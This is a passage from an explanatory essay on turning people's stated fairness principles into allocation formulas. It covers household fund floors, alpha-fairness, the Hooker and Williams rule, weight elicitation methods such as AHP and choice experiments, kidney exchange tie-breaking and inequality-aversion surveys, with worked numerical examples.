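| 600 × square root of household size | 449 | 1,551 | 621 | 155 | 614 | 610 |

B's share varies more than ninefold, from 90 to 840, although all three floors implement the same sentence from the consultation. The household with the largest share also changes, from D under the first floor to B under the second and, by a narrow margin, A under the third.

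Part of the variation comes from the height of the floor (1,000 versus 600). A floor of 600 per household would give B 170. If the specifier keeps the figure at 600 and changes only the adjustment for size, B's share still ranges from 155 to 840.

B's income is 1,600, so it has no shortfall until *e* reaches about 0.71. Below that point B gets between 142 and 170, and above it B's share climbs steeply. Whether *e* is 0.3 or 0.5 therefore hardly matters to B, but raising it from 0.7 to 1 increases B's share by about 700.

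A floor per person also doesn't ensure that each person gets enough, because the fund pays the household and its members decide how to divide the money. A specifier who cares especially about children might have to provide something that reaches them directly, such as school meals, which would change the currency as well as the unit.

### A month or a lifetime

The unit includes a period of time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts equality at the start of people's lives with equality in how their lives turn out. A fund usually considers a much shorter period, for example by using last month's income.

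Suppose C's income of 700 came from a bad month, and its average over the year was 1,100. Using the yearly average, C would have no shortfall against the floor of 1,000 per household, and its payment would fall from 570 to 360. The others would gain, with A receiving 580, B 120 and D 940.

The case for measuring income monthly is that households have to pay rent and buy food now, and may have no savings from better times. But monthly figures favour households with irregular incomes. If the floor is 1,000 a month, a household that earns 500 and 1,500 in alternate months has a shortfall of 500 every other month, while a household that earns a steady 1,000 never has a shortfall, although both earn the same over the year.

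A lifetime view would distinguish a student with little money now but good prospects from an older worker who has been poor for decades, but it would require forecasts of income, which are least reliable for the young. The specifier could use different periods for the two halves of the participants' sentence, comparing incomes with the floor each month but counting contributions over many years. Participants who said that people who paid in should get something for it may well have been thinking of a long record of contributions.

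### Equal chances or equal outcomes

Suppose the fund could make only one grant of 2,000. A lottery would give each household a one-in-four chance, worth 500 on average, the same amount as an equal split. After the draw, however, one household would have 2,000 and the others nothing.

A lottery can therefore satisfy someone who wants everyone treated alike, but not someone who wants everyone to have enough. If the floor is 1,000 per household, any draw would leave at least two households below it, whereas divided payments could bring every household up to the floor with 900 left over.

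The specifier could make each person's chance of winning proportional to the strength of their claim, so that someone with a weaker claim is less likely to win but is not excluded.

The specifier must also choose the unit for the lottery. One ticket per household gives household B a 25% chance, while one ticket per person gives it 50%. The period matters too. With monthly draws and one ticket per household, each household could expect three grants a year but would still have a 3% chance of receiving none (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

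### How to ask participants

The specifier can find out what participants mean by showing them pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* describes fruit problems in which the two recipients differed in at most one of needs, tastes and beliefs. The pairs below apply this method to the household fund.

| Question | What differs between the two cases | If participants treat the cases differently |
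|---|---|---|
| Is income the whole currency? | One household must pay for a wheelchair | The rule should take account of what people can do with their income |
| Do tastes count like needs? | One household spends 200 on medicine, the other 200 on wine | The rule should record why the money is spent |
| Household or person? | One household has a single member, the other has four | The rule should adjust for size |
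| Month or longer? | One household had a high income until last month | The rule should include past income |
| Chances or outcomes? | One scheme pays 500 to each of four households, the other draws lots for 2,000 | Equal chances are not enough, or are better |

The adjustment for size can then come from asking participants what income a household of four would need to be as well off as a single person on 600. An answer of 600 means *e* = 0, 1,200 means 0.5, and 2,400 means 1. An answer of 1,500 gives *e* = ln(2.5) / ln(4), or about 0.66. Someone who gives that answer should also say a household of two needs about 950. If their figure is very different, the formula doesn't fit their view, and a simple list of floors by household size would work better.

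Paired cases can mislead when participants fill in missing details, so the descriptions should include facts such as ages. Showing both cases to the same person may also suggest that the difference ought to matter. Giving each case to different people avoids this, but shows only the average shift in responses. A preference found in one pair may not hold in others, since people who ignore household size when comparing well-off households may care about it a great deal when comparing poor ones.

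Participants may also choose a currency for which the fund has no data. If they care most about warmth, the specifier could use heating bills as a proxy, but a household that can't afford heating will have a low bill. Officials could visit homes and ask people how cold they feel, though many would resent it. So it is worth asking participants which records the fund may use, as well as what they want it to equalise.

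## What forms can a compromise between principles take?

Once participants have settled what to share and among whom, the specifier still has to combine their principles into one formula. Possible compromises differ in how far one principle can override another.

In this invented example, a charity can run only one of three training schemes for the same three people. The table shows what each person would earn per month after each scheme.

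| Scheme | Lowest earner | Middle earner | Highest earner | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | 1,200 | 1,900 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| Q | 500 | 800 | 1,700 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| R | 600 | 700 | 800 | 2,100 | 700 |

P has the highest total, R does most for the worst off, and Q lies between them. In the formulas below, *uᵢ* is the outcome for claimant *i*, *n* is the number of claimants, and *m* is the lowest outcome.

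### Weighted sums

The simplest form is the weighted sum that point systems use:

*w₁* × (score on the first principle) + *w₂* × (score on the second)

If a compromise adds together the scores for two principles, a large enough gain on one makes up for any loss on the other. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) points out that this works badly when the scores have different units. It gives the example of the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

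Suppose the specifier gives total earnings a weight of 0.1 and equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a weight of 0.9. If the specifier counts earnings in thousands, R wins with 1.05 points against 0.96 for Q and 0.92 for P. If the specifier keeps the same weights but counts earnings in single units, P wins with about 331 points against 211 for R.

In their model for distributing food from a food bank, Eisenhandler and Tzur instead multiplied the total by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The choice of units then makes no difference, and Q would rank first here. But Chen and Hooker show that this is still a weighted sum, with a fixed weight on equality that needs justification. Finding weights that reflect what people want is a separate task.

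### Strict ranking

Under a strict ranking, the first principle decides and the second only breaks ties. The ranking selects P if the total comes first and R if the worst off come first.

Exact ties are rare when outcomes are amounts of money, so the second principle hardly ever has an effect. A fourth scheme that paid the three people 599, 5,000 and 5,000 would lose to R because of a single unit. The specifier could treat differences below 50 as ties, but would then have to justify that threshold.

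A ranking can also apply to people. The leximax rule first makes the worst-off person's outcome as good as possible, then the second worst-off person's, and so on.

### A floor under the average

The floor-constrained average is the rule

maximise (1/*n*) Σ *uᵢ*, subject to *uᵢ* ≥ *f* for every *i*

where *f* is the floor. It picks the highest average among the options that leave nobody below the floor. P wins with a floor of up to 200, Q with a floor above 200 and up to 500, and R with a floor above 500 and up to 600.

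No scheme meets a floor of 601, so the specifier needs a fallback, such as choosing the scheme with the highest minimum. The rule also rejects schemes that fall just short of the floor. With a floor of 500, it would reject a version of Q that paid the lowest earner 499, even if that version paid the other two earners thousands more. How to set the floor is a separate question.

### A mix of the minimum and the average

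Another rule gives the worst-off person extra weight without guaranteeing any particular amount:

(1 − λ) × average + λ × *m*

The score depends only on the average when λ = 0 and only on the minimum when λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, Q scores 750 and the other two schemes score 650 each. Q scores highest for any λ between 0.25 and 0.75.

How much weight a "half and half" rule gives the worst-off person depends on the number of claimants and on what is being mixed. This formula, which mixes the minimum with the average, counts the worst-off person four times as much as each of the others when there are three claimants, and 101 times as much when there are 100. If the rule mixes the minimum with the total instead, the worst-off person always counts twice as much as each of the others, and P and Q tie.

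The mix also doesn't measure inequality among the people above the minimum. Outcomes of 500, 600 and 1,900 score the same as 500, 1,200 and 1,300, because both have the same minimum and average.

### Alpha-fairness

Alpha-fairness is a family of rules with one adjustable number, α:

Σ *uᵢ*¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − α), or Σ ln *uᵢ* when α = 1

Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, call α the "inequality aversion parameter".

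- At α = 0, the formula adds up the outcomes, so P wins.
- At α = 1, it ranks options in the same way as multiplying the outcomes together, and Q wins. Engineers call this proportional fairness and use it to share bandwidth and time traffic signals.
- As α approaches infinity, only the lowest outcome matters, and R wins.

In this example, P wins until α reaches about 0.55, Q from there to about 3.6, and R beyond that.

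The number α sets how large a loss to a richer person can be offset by a given gain to a poorer one. If one person has four times as much as another, a gain of 1 for the poorer person offsets a loss to the richer of 1 at α = 0, 4 at α = 1, and 16 at α = 2.

When the currency is money, α can reflect how enjoyment rises with income rather than a concern for fairness. For example, if everyone's enjoyment rises with the square root of income, someone who only wants to maximize total enjoyment will rank income distributions exactly as α = 0.5 does.

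The formula gives odd results when inequality is extreme. At α = 1, outcomes of 100 and 100 score the same as 1 and 10,000, since both pairs multiply to 10,000. Chen and Hooker note that for any α of 1 or more, perfect equality can score no better than an outcome in which one person has arbitrarily more than the other.

### The Hooker and Williams rule

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, start from the idea that policy should help the worst off unless this takes too much from others. For two people, the score of an option is

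- 2*m* + Δ, if the gap between them is smaller than Δ;
- *u₁* + *u₂*, if the gap is Δ or more.

The worst-off person has priority while the gap is small, and total benefit takes over when it is large. Adding Δ in the first case prevents a jump in the score at the switch. For *n* people, the formula becomes

(*n* − 1)Δ + Σ max(*uᵢ* − Δ, *m*)

The rule counts everyone within Δ of the worst-off person as if they were at that person's level. It counts everyone further up at their own level, apart from a constant. It ranks options by their total when Δ = 0 and by their minimum when Δ is very large. It chooses option P when Δ is below 600, Q when Δ is between 600 and 900, and R when Δ is above 900.

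The worst off lose their priority when the gap is wide because the rule is meant for cases such as when one patient is very hard to treat, and closing the gap would leave the other almost as ill.

Williams and Cookson also proposed the reverse rule for two people, which maximises the total until the gap reaches Δ and then gives priority to the worst off. Chen and Hooker extend it to larger groups by ignoring whatever a person has beyond *m* + Δ. The two rules can select different options for the same Δ. At Δ = 200, Hooker and Williams's rule selects P and the reverse rule selects R, while at Δ = 1,500 the selections are swapped.

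Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, explain that the main weakness of the Hooker and Williams rule is that it overlooks differences among disadvantaged people. With Δ = 700, Q would score the same if its middle earner dropped from 800 to 500, since both amounts are within 700 of the lowest. To fix this, they combine total benefit with leximax. Their rule settles the lowest outcome first, then the next lowest, and so on until it reaches someone more than Δ above the worst off.

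Hooker and Williams cite Yaari and Bar-Hillel's grapefruit experiment as indirect evidence that people want to limit how much others sacrifice for the worst off. The experiment supports such a limit, but Hooker and Williams' rule only partly fits the results. With any Δ between 640 and about 909 milligrams, the rule divides the vitamins equally when Smith gets 50 or 20 milligrams from each grapefruit, as most respondents did. When Smith gets only 9.1, the rule switches abruptly to giving Jones all the grapefruit, but equal division was still the most popular choice.

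### Numbers that participants can discuss

A specifier can get a value for *f* by asking people "What is the least anyone should have to live on?" and a value for Δ by asking "How far above the worst-off person can someone be and still deserve priority?" Both answers are amounts of money, or whatever else the rule distributes. No such question exists for α, which Chen and Hooker say has no apparent meaning outside its formula.

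That goes slightly too far, because whoever specifies the rule can ask about the exchange rate. Someone who would take up to 4 units from a person with four times as much to give 1 unit to the poorer person has an α of 1. But the same α also commits them to a rate of 2 when one person has twice as much, and 10 when one has ten times as much. People who find one of these rates reasonable may reject the others.

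Participants could also choose between results. Hooker and Williams suggest calculating allocations for several values of Δ in typical cases, then using the value that produces the most popular or least objectionable allocation. This would work for α too. The specifier could also show participants the price of fairness, which is the share of the total they give up for a fairer result. Choosing Q over P lowers total earnings by 9%, and choosing R lowers them by 36%.

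The researchers who developed the rule argue that Δ is easier to understand. This is plausible, but their tests covered computing times and allocations, not whether members of the public understood the question.

Even a number that is easy to understand can have unexpected effects. Hooker and Williams applied their rule to a health budget of £3 million and 33 groups of patients, measuring outcomes in quality-adjusted life years. With Δ = 5.59, the budget paid for heart bypass operations in eight of nine groups and dialysis in five of twelve. With Δ = 5.60, it paid for bypasses in two groups and dialysis in eleven. The difference of 0.01 years is less than four days, too small for any participant to be expected to have a view on it. The specifier should therefore show people what happens on either side of the value they choose.

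### Why a fixed fund needs a floor-first split

The floor-constrained average is useful for choosing between training schemes because the schemes lead to different totals. In the household fund, incomes and payments add up to 5,500 however the specifier divides the money. For a given group, the option with the highest total also has the highest average, as *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out, so every division of the fund has the same average.

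At the earlier floor of 600 per person, covering the shortfalls uses 1,600 of the 2,000. Any division of the other 400 satisfies the rule equally well, so whoever specifies the rule needs a second principle to divide the rest, which a floor-first split provides.

This changes if outcomes are measured in benefit instead of money. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes a bank with 5,000 to lend, where an applicant's expected benefit is the size of the loan times the predicted chance of repaying it. Lending 100 creates a benefit of 90 if the applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, but only 50 if the chance is 50%. The total benefit then depends on how the bank divides the fund, so a floor-constrained average makes sense again.

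### Floor-first or half-and-half

Let *T* be the fund, *sᵢ* a household's shortfall, *cᵢ* what it has paid in, and *S* and *C* the totals of the shortfalls and contributions. A floor-first split pays each household

*sᵢ* + (*T* − *S*) × *cᵢ* / *C*

provided the fund can cover all the shortfalls. The specifier could instead divide half the fund in proportion to shortfalls and half in proportion to contributions:

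*T* × (½ × *sᵢ* / *S* + ½ × *cᵢ* / *C*)

With a floor of 600 per person, the two rules give these payments.

| Household | Shortfall | Paid in | Floor-first | Half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 400 | 160 | 400 |
| B | 800 | 100 | 840 | 600 |
| C | 500 | 300 | 620 | 612.50 |
| D | 300 | 200 | 380 | 387.50 |

Both rules are consistent with "need and contribution". C and D would receive nearly the same amount whichever one the specifier used, but the half-and-half rule gives A 240 more and B 240 less than the other rule does, leaving B 200 below its floor.

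The floor-first payments match those from a weighted mix with 80% for shortfalls and 20% for contributions, because the shortfalls happen to take up 80% of this fund. A participant who approves of the payments may therefore have either rule in mind. The two rules give different payments when the size of the fund changes.

| Fund | A, floor-first | A, half-and-half | B, floor-first | B, half-and-half |
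|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 320 | 800 | 480 |
| 2,000 | 160 | 400 | 840 | 600 |
| 3,200 | 640 | 640 | 960 | 960 |
| 4,000 | 960 | 800 | 1,040 | 1,200 |

If the fund is small, a floor-first rule spends all of it on shortfalls and leaves nothing to reward contribution. A half-and-half rule reserves half the fund for shortfalls, which is more than they require when the fund is large. With a fund of 4,000, for example, B receives 1,000 from that half despite being only 800 short.

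### What the wording can settle

Some phrases point towards one form more than another.

| What a participant says | Form it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Those in need come first" | Strict ranking or floor-first | When a household stops being in need |
| "Everyone should have at least enough to live on" | A floor | The amount, and how to share the rest |
| "Contribution should also count" | A weighted sum | The weights |
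| "Help the worst off, unless it costs everyone else too much" | Hooker and Williams | The size of Δ |
| "Do the most good, unless the gap gets too wide" | The reverse of Hooker and Williams | The size of Δ |

These matches rest on ordinary usage, and people often use words loosely. "First" may mean that contribution matters only once every need is met, or it may simply mean that need is very important, in which case a heavy weight would suit. "Unless" shows that one principle has a limit, but the specifier must read the whole sentence to see which one.

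In the participants' sentence about the household fund, "enough" suggests a floor, and "something" for those who paid in suggests that a reward of any size is acceptable. If "enough" means 600 per person, floor-first fits this sentence better than half-and-half, which leaves B short. But with a fund of 1,600, floor-first would give A nothing for the 400 it paid in, and neither rule would satisfy the whole sentence.

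Wording can therefore rule out some forms, but it seldom leaves just one and rarely provides the numbers. The specifier can learn more by asking participants a follow-up question about a smaller fund. If they think A should still get something when the fund drops to 1,600, they don't want a strict floor-first split.

### Compromises that nobody asked for

A combined rule, like the average of a divided group's answers, may match no one's view. If half the participants want to divide the fund by shortfall (1,000 for B) and half by contribution (200 for B), weighting the two rules equally gives B 600, which neither half proposed.

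This objection fails for people who hold a hybrid principle, because they asked for a combined rule. For a divided group, a defender can reply that the aim is a result both camps can accept, even if neither would have chosen it. Half-and-half moves B's payment 400 away from what each camp wanted, while adopting one camp's rule would move it 800 away from what the other wanted. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that the camps would accept the middle. People who believe that B has a right to 1,000 may not see 600 as a partial success. The specifier could also give each principle its own part of the supply, though with money that can lead to the same payments.

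A compromise can even do worse than a single principle on both total benefit and equity. In the health example, giving priority only to the worst off produced an average of 7.19 quality-adjusted life years per person. Values of Δ between 5.60 and 15.4, which were meant to give total benefit more influence, produced only 7.03 to 7.13. This happened because the budget had to cover a whole group of patients or none of it, so small changes in priority caused large shifts in spending. Hooker and Williams concede that one could reject these solutions, since the single principle did better on both counts. Comparing every compromise with the results of each principle alone can catch such cases.

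## How can weights be drawn from what people say?

Few people can say that need should count for 0.57 and merit for 0.14, so researchers ask easier questions and calculate the weights from the answers.

### Rating and ranking

The simplest method is direct rating. Participants score each principle from 0 to 100, and the specifier divides each score by the participant's total. Someone who rates need at 100, equality at 80 and merit at 60 gets weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

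A participant can give every principle 100 here, because rating one highly doesn't require rating another lower. Partly for this reason, *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* instead used methods that force people to trade criteria off against each other.

Participants can also rank the principles, and a formula then supplies the numbers. With *K* principles, the rank-order centroid method gives the one in place *i* a weight of

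(1/*K*) × (1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*K*)

For three principles, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. They are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, so someone who puts need barely ahead of equality gets the same weights as someone who thinks equality hardly matters.

### Pairwise comparison

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare the principles two at a time and judge how many times as important one is as the other. Alcorn's *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* describes how the American transplant network has used it to consult people about allocating lungs, kidneys and pancreases.

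Suppose a participant says that need counts twice as much as equality, equality twice as much as merit, and need four times as much as merit. These answers are consistent, because 2 × 2 = 4, and the weights for need, equality and merit are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

Now suppose the last answer is 2 instead of 4. No set of weights fits all three answers, so the method looks for a compromise. With three principles, it comes to the same thing as multiplying each principle's three ratios (including 1 for the comparison with itself), taking the cube root, and dividing by the total:

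- need: ∛(1 × 2 × 2) = 1.59, a weight of 0.49;
- equality: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1, a weight of 0.31;
- merit: ∛(½ × ½ × 1) = 0.63, a weight of 0.20.

The consistency check measures how much a participant's answers contradict each other. It uses λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals *n*, the number of principles, when all the answers agree and is larger when they do not. The check calculates (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1) and divides it by the average of the same quantity for tables filled in at random. In the example, λ is about 3.05 and the final ratio is about 0.05. Ratios up to 0.1 are usually accepted, so this participant passes.

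Passing means only that the answers are far from random. The participant may have misjudged any one of the three, and the weights depend on which answer is corrected.

| Correction | Need | Equality | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need counts 4 times merit, not 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Need counts the same as equality, not twice | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Equality counts the same as merit, not twice | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
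| None (the method's compromise) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Under the compromise weights, need counts 1.6 times as much as equality and 2.5 times as much as merit, and equality counts 1.6 times as much as merit. The participant gave none of these answers. It would be better to show her that her answers conflict and ask which one she wants to change.

Averaging a divided group's answers is misleading here too, and the consistency check does not detect the disagreement. If one participant says need counts four times as much as merit and another says the reverse, the geometric mean of their answers is 1, which is perfectly consistent with equal weights.

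### Why weights mean nothing without scales

Suppose everyone agrees that need and contribution count equally. Claimant X has a need score of 0.6 and has paid in 300. Claimant Y has a need score of 0.8 and has paid in 100. The specifier has to convert the contributions to a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them to the need scores, and must decide which amount counts as 1.

| Contribution that counts as 1 | X | Y | Winner |
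|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525 | X |
| 2,000 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425 | Y |

The two claimants tie when 1,000 counts as 1. Below that X wins, and above it Y does, with "equal weights" throughout.

Programs often set the top of the scale at the highest value in the data. If the highest value is 400 and a new claimant who has paid in 2,000 applies, Y overtakes X although nothing about either has changed. A fixed scale prevents this, but someone still has to choose its limits.

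Rating and pairwise comparison both have the problem when the questions are about principles in the abstract. A participant who says that need counts as much as contribution has not been told how much of each to compare.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks participants how important it is to move each attribute from its worst level to its best, with both levels stated by the specifier. Participants rank these "swings" by importance, and the top one gets 100 points. They then score the others relative to it, so a swing half as important gets 50. Each attribute's weight is its swing's points divided by the total points for all swings.

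For the fund, the specifier could describe a claimant with no need who has paid in nothing, and ask whether being in the greatest need or having paid in 400 should raise that claimant's priority more. A participant who finds these equally important gives both swings 100 points, for weights of 0.5 each. If the payment swing went up to 2,000 instead, and she thinks every unit paid in counts the same, she should give that swing 100 points and the need swing only 20. The weights become 5/6 for payments and 1/6 for need, and X beats Y by 0.225 to 0.175, so X wins on both scales because the weights were adjusted to the scale.

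This only works if participants pay attention to the range. Someone who thinks "they matter equally" and awards 100 points each time, regardless of the figures, recreates the original problem.

### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, such as the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants choose between cases rather than setting weights themselves. Researchers then fit a statistical model to find the weights that best predict those choices.

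Suppose the fitted score for a claimant is

2 × (need) + 0.005 × (amount paid in)

X scores 2.7 and Y scores 2.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this lead of 0.6 means that participants would choose X about 65% of the time. The ratio of the two coefficients gives an exchange rate, in which having paid in 100 counts as much as 0.25 of need. That rate has units, so rescaling the data can't change it unnoticed.

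Researchers often report the "relative importance" of each attribute, which is the largest difference it can make to the score, as a percentage of the sum of these differences for all attributes. This percentage depends on the range of values each attribute can take. If contributions run from 0 to 400, need and contribution each account for 50%. If contributions run from 0 to 2,000, contribution accounts for 83%. Anyone who copies such a percentage into a rule must also copy the range.

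Choice experiments need expert design and larger samples than swing weighting, according to Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024) in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*. Choice experiments also suit only a short list of attributes, because comparing long descriptions is tiring. Swing weighting can handle more attributes and gives each person's weights directly.

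### From survey choices to kidney matches

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built choices of this sort into an allocation program in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the standard algorithm then chooses among them arbitrarily.

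The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came up most often as something to consider (80 mentions), followed by health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53) and general health (44). The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. Dependents got 18 mentions, which was below the cutoff.

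The researchers then reduced each of the three attributes to two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. That makes eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people chose between the patients in every pair, which produced 8,092 choices. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices to give each profile *i* a score *pᵢ*. In this model, the chance of choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is *pᵢ*/(*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

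| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then, among the sets of transplants that reach that number, picks the one with the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores this way because nobody in the survey had chosen between different numbers of patients.

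Without the restriction, the program would have maximised the total score and saved one patient with the top profile (a score of 1) over four with the next (0.236 each). These scores measure how reliably people pick a patient with the top profile over one with the next. Freedman and colleagues stress that they do not make saving the first patient four times as important.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, both versions of the algorithm matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard version matched about the same share of patients in every profile. With the tie-break, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other patients could usually find a kidney under either version.

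The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches hardly changed. The spacing can still decide a case. If the choice is between saving one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, or saving two with the second profile, the first option has the higher total under the survey scores (1.003 to 0.473) and the second has the higher total under the even weights (1.998 to 1.993). Such cases evidently had little effect overall. Spacing is likely to matter more in a fund that divides money by points, where every change in a weight changes the payments.

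Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend its weights for real patients. Their participants came from an online work platform and had no medical advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The model also pools everyone's choices, though the researchers mention that each person could instead be modelled separately and the models' outputs combined by vote.

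### Asking how much equality is worth

Some surveys estimate a single parameter for the trade-off between a larger total and a more equal distribution. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told participants that the poorest fifth of people could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74, then asked them to choose between two programmes.

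In each of seven questions, Programme A added 7 years for the rich and 3 for the poor. Programme B always added 3 years for the rich, but its gain for the poor fell from 8 years in the first question to 2 in the last. Most people start by choosing B and switch to A when B no longer helps the poor enough. Someone who chooses B when it adds 4 years for the poor, but switches to A when B adds only 3, is assumed to be indifferent at 3.5. For that person, 65 years for the poor and 81 for the rich must be exactly as good as 65.5 for the poor and 77 for the rich.

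The researchers used the Atkinson welfare function, which has the same form as alpha-fairness, with the inequality-aversion parameter written as ε instead of α. They looked for the value that makes the two outcomes equal:

65¹⁻ᵋ + 81¹⁻ᵋ = 65.5¹⁻ᵋ + 77¹⁻ᵋ

The solution is ε = 10.95, which was also the survey median. At this value, a small health gain for the poorest fifth counts about 7 times as much as the same gain for the richest ((74/62)ᵋ ≈ 7).

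Views vary widely around that median, and the possible values of ε run from −2.08 to infinity. Of the 244 people in the analysis, 51% gave the poor some finite extra weight, and 16% favoured the rich. Another 27% would accept a smaller gain for the poor to narrow the gap, a view that no value of ε can represent. Many answers also followed no recognisable pattern. In the working-paper version, Robson and colleagues set aside 158 of 404 usable respondents for this reason, although the median stayed the same when they readmitted about half of them.

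The questions allow only 15 possible results, so the published confidence interval of 10.95 to 10.95 makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The next possible result below 10.95 is 7.43, which implies a weight of 3.7 instead of 7, and the next one above is infinity.

That gap is wide enough to reverse a decision. The English researchers applied their result to two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone produced more health in total, while reminding people in poor areas reduced inequality. The targeted reminder is better only if ε is above 8, which is true of the median of 10.95 but not of 7.43.

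Later surveys with similar questions have found very different medians. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, found a median of 5.36, which implies a weight of 2.6, and list results from 3.52 in Norway to 27.16 in Australia. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, found a median of 12.12, with the middle half of respondents ranging from 5.97 to infinity. The American parameter is higher than the English one, but it implies a slightly lower weight, 6.7, because the American survey described a smaller gap in health.

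Some of these differences may reflect national attitudes, and some may reflect the researchers' decisions about whose answers to keep. The Dutch study kept 472 of 1,101 people after tests of comprehension, speed and consistency. The most extreme egalitarian category made up 20% of classifiable answers among people who did worst on the tests, compared with 5% among those who did best. Strict screening probably removes a lot of careless clicking, but it also disproportionately removes people who are older, poorer or less educated, and reweighting the sample can't fully restore their views.

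Any single figure may also match very few people's views. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei, in *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, found two peaks in the distribution of people's aversion to health inequality, with nearly half showing very little aversion.

### Different methods, different weights

If these methods measure the same thing, they should give the same weights for the same people. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, in which 459 Dutch adults with diabetes judged blood sugar monitors. Each person did a choice experiment and a swing-weighting exercise, in random order, on the same seven attributes.

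Cost and precision received the most weight in both the choice experiment and swing weighting. But the most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the choice experiment, and only 1.4 times in swing weighting.

Veldwijk and colleagues made a similar comparison with 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. Survival ranked first with both methods, but the overall order of the attributes differed, and the choice experiment again spread the weights further apart. Individual patients' two rankings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

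These patients were choosing for themselves rather than dividing something among others, so the size of the disagreement may not carry over to fairness. Suppose it did, and a specifier divided the household fund by shortfall and contribution, with a floor of 600 per person. If need had 14.9 times the weight of contribution, household A would get 50 and household B 950. If it had 1.4 times the weight, A would get 333 and B 667.

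It is hard to say which method gives more accurate weights. Whichello and colleagues prefer the choice experiment, which participants found easier and which separated the attributes more clearly. Clear separation is useful but does not show that the weights are right. People may exaggerate differences in a choice experiment by looking at only one or two attributes, or understate them in swing weighting because they are reluctant to give low scores to anything that matters.

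Studies of inequality aversion point to the same difficulty, though less directly, because they questioned different people. In *Aversion to Health Inequality*, Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023) had 337 people in the UK use sliders to divide a budget among three imaginary individuals, some of whom gained more health from each unit than others. The median ε was 3.2, far below the 10.95 from the English trade-off questions. Part of the gap may arise because the individuals were anonymous, while the English questions compared rich and poor groups. But even within the slider experiment, fitting one model to everyone's choices gave an ε of 1.4. At the English levels of health, an ε of 1.4 would give the poorest fifth 1.3 times the weight of the richest, 3.2 would give them 1.8 times, and 10.95 would give them 7 times.

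A specifier who can use only one method can still check its result with the participants. The specifier could tell them that household A would get 50 under these weights, and ask whether that is what they meant when they said those who paid in should get "something". This would reveal bad weights faster than another round of scoring.

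## How did the US transplant system turn community priorities into points?

American organ allocation is probably the best-documented case of turning stated priorities into a working rule, because the surveys, formulas and minutes are public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

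The first long public dispute was over kidneys. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how the network spent about ten years replacing a rule that relied heavily on waiting time. An early proposal favoured patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant. Critics objected that this disadvantaged older patients. After hearings and several redrafts, the network reached a compromise that took effect in 2014. Waiting time remained central, but the best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival. This matching was still in force when the kidney committee met in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

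### From classes to a score

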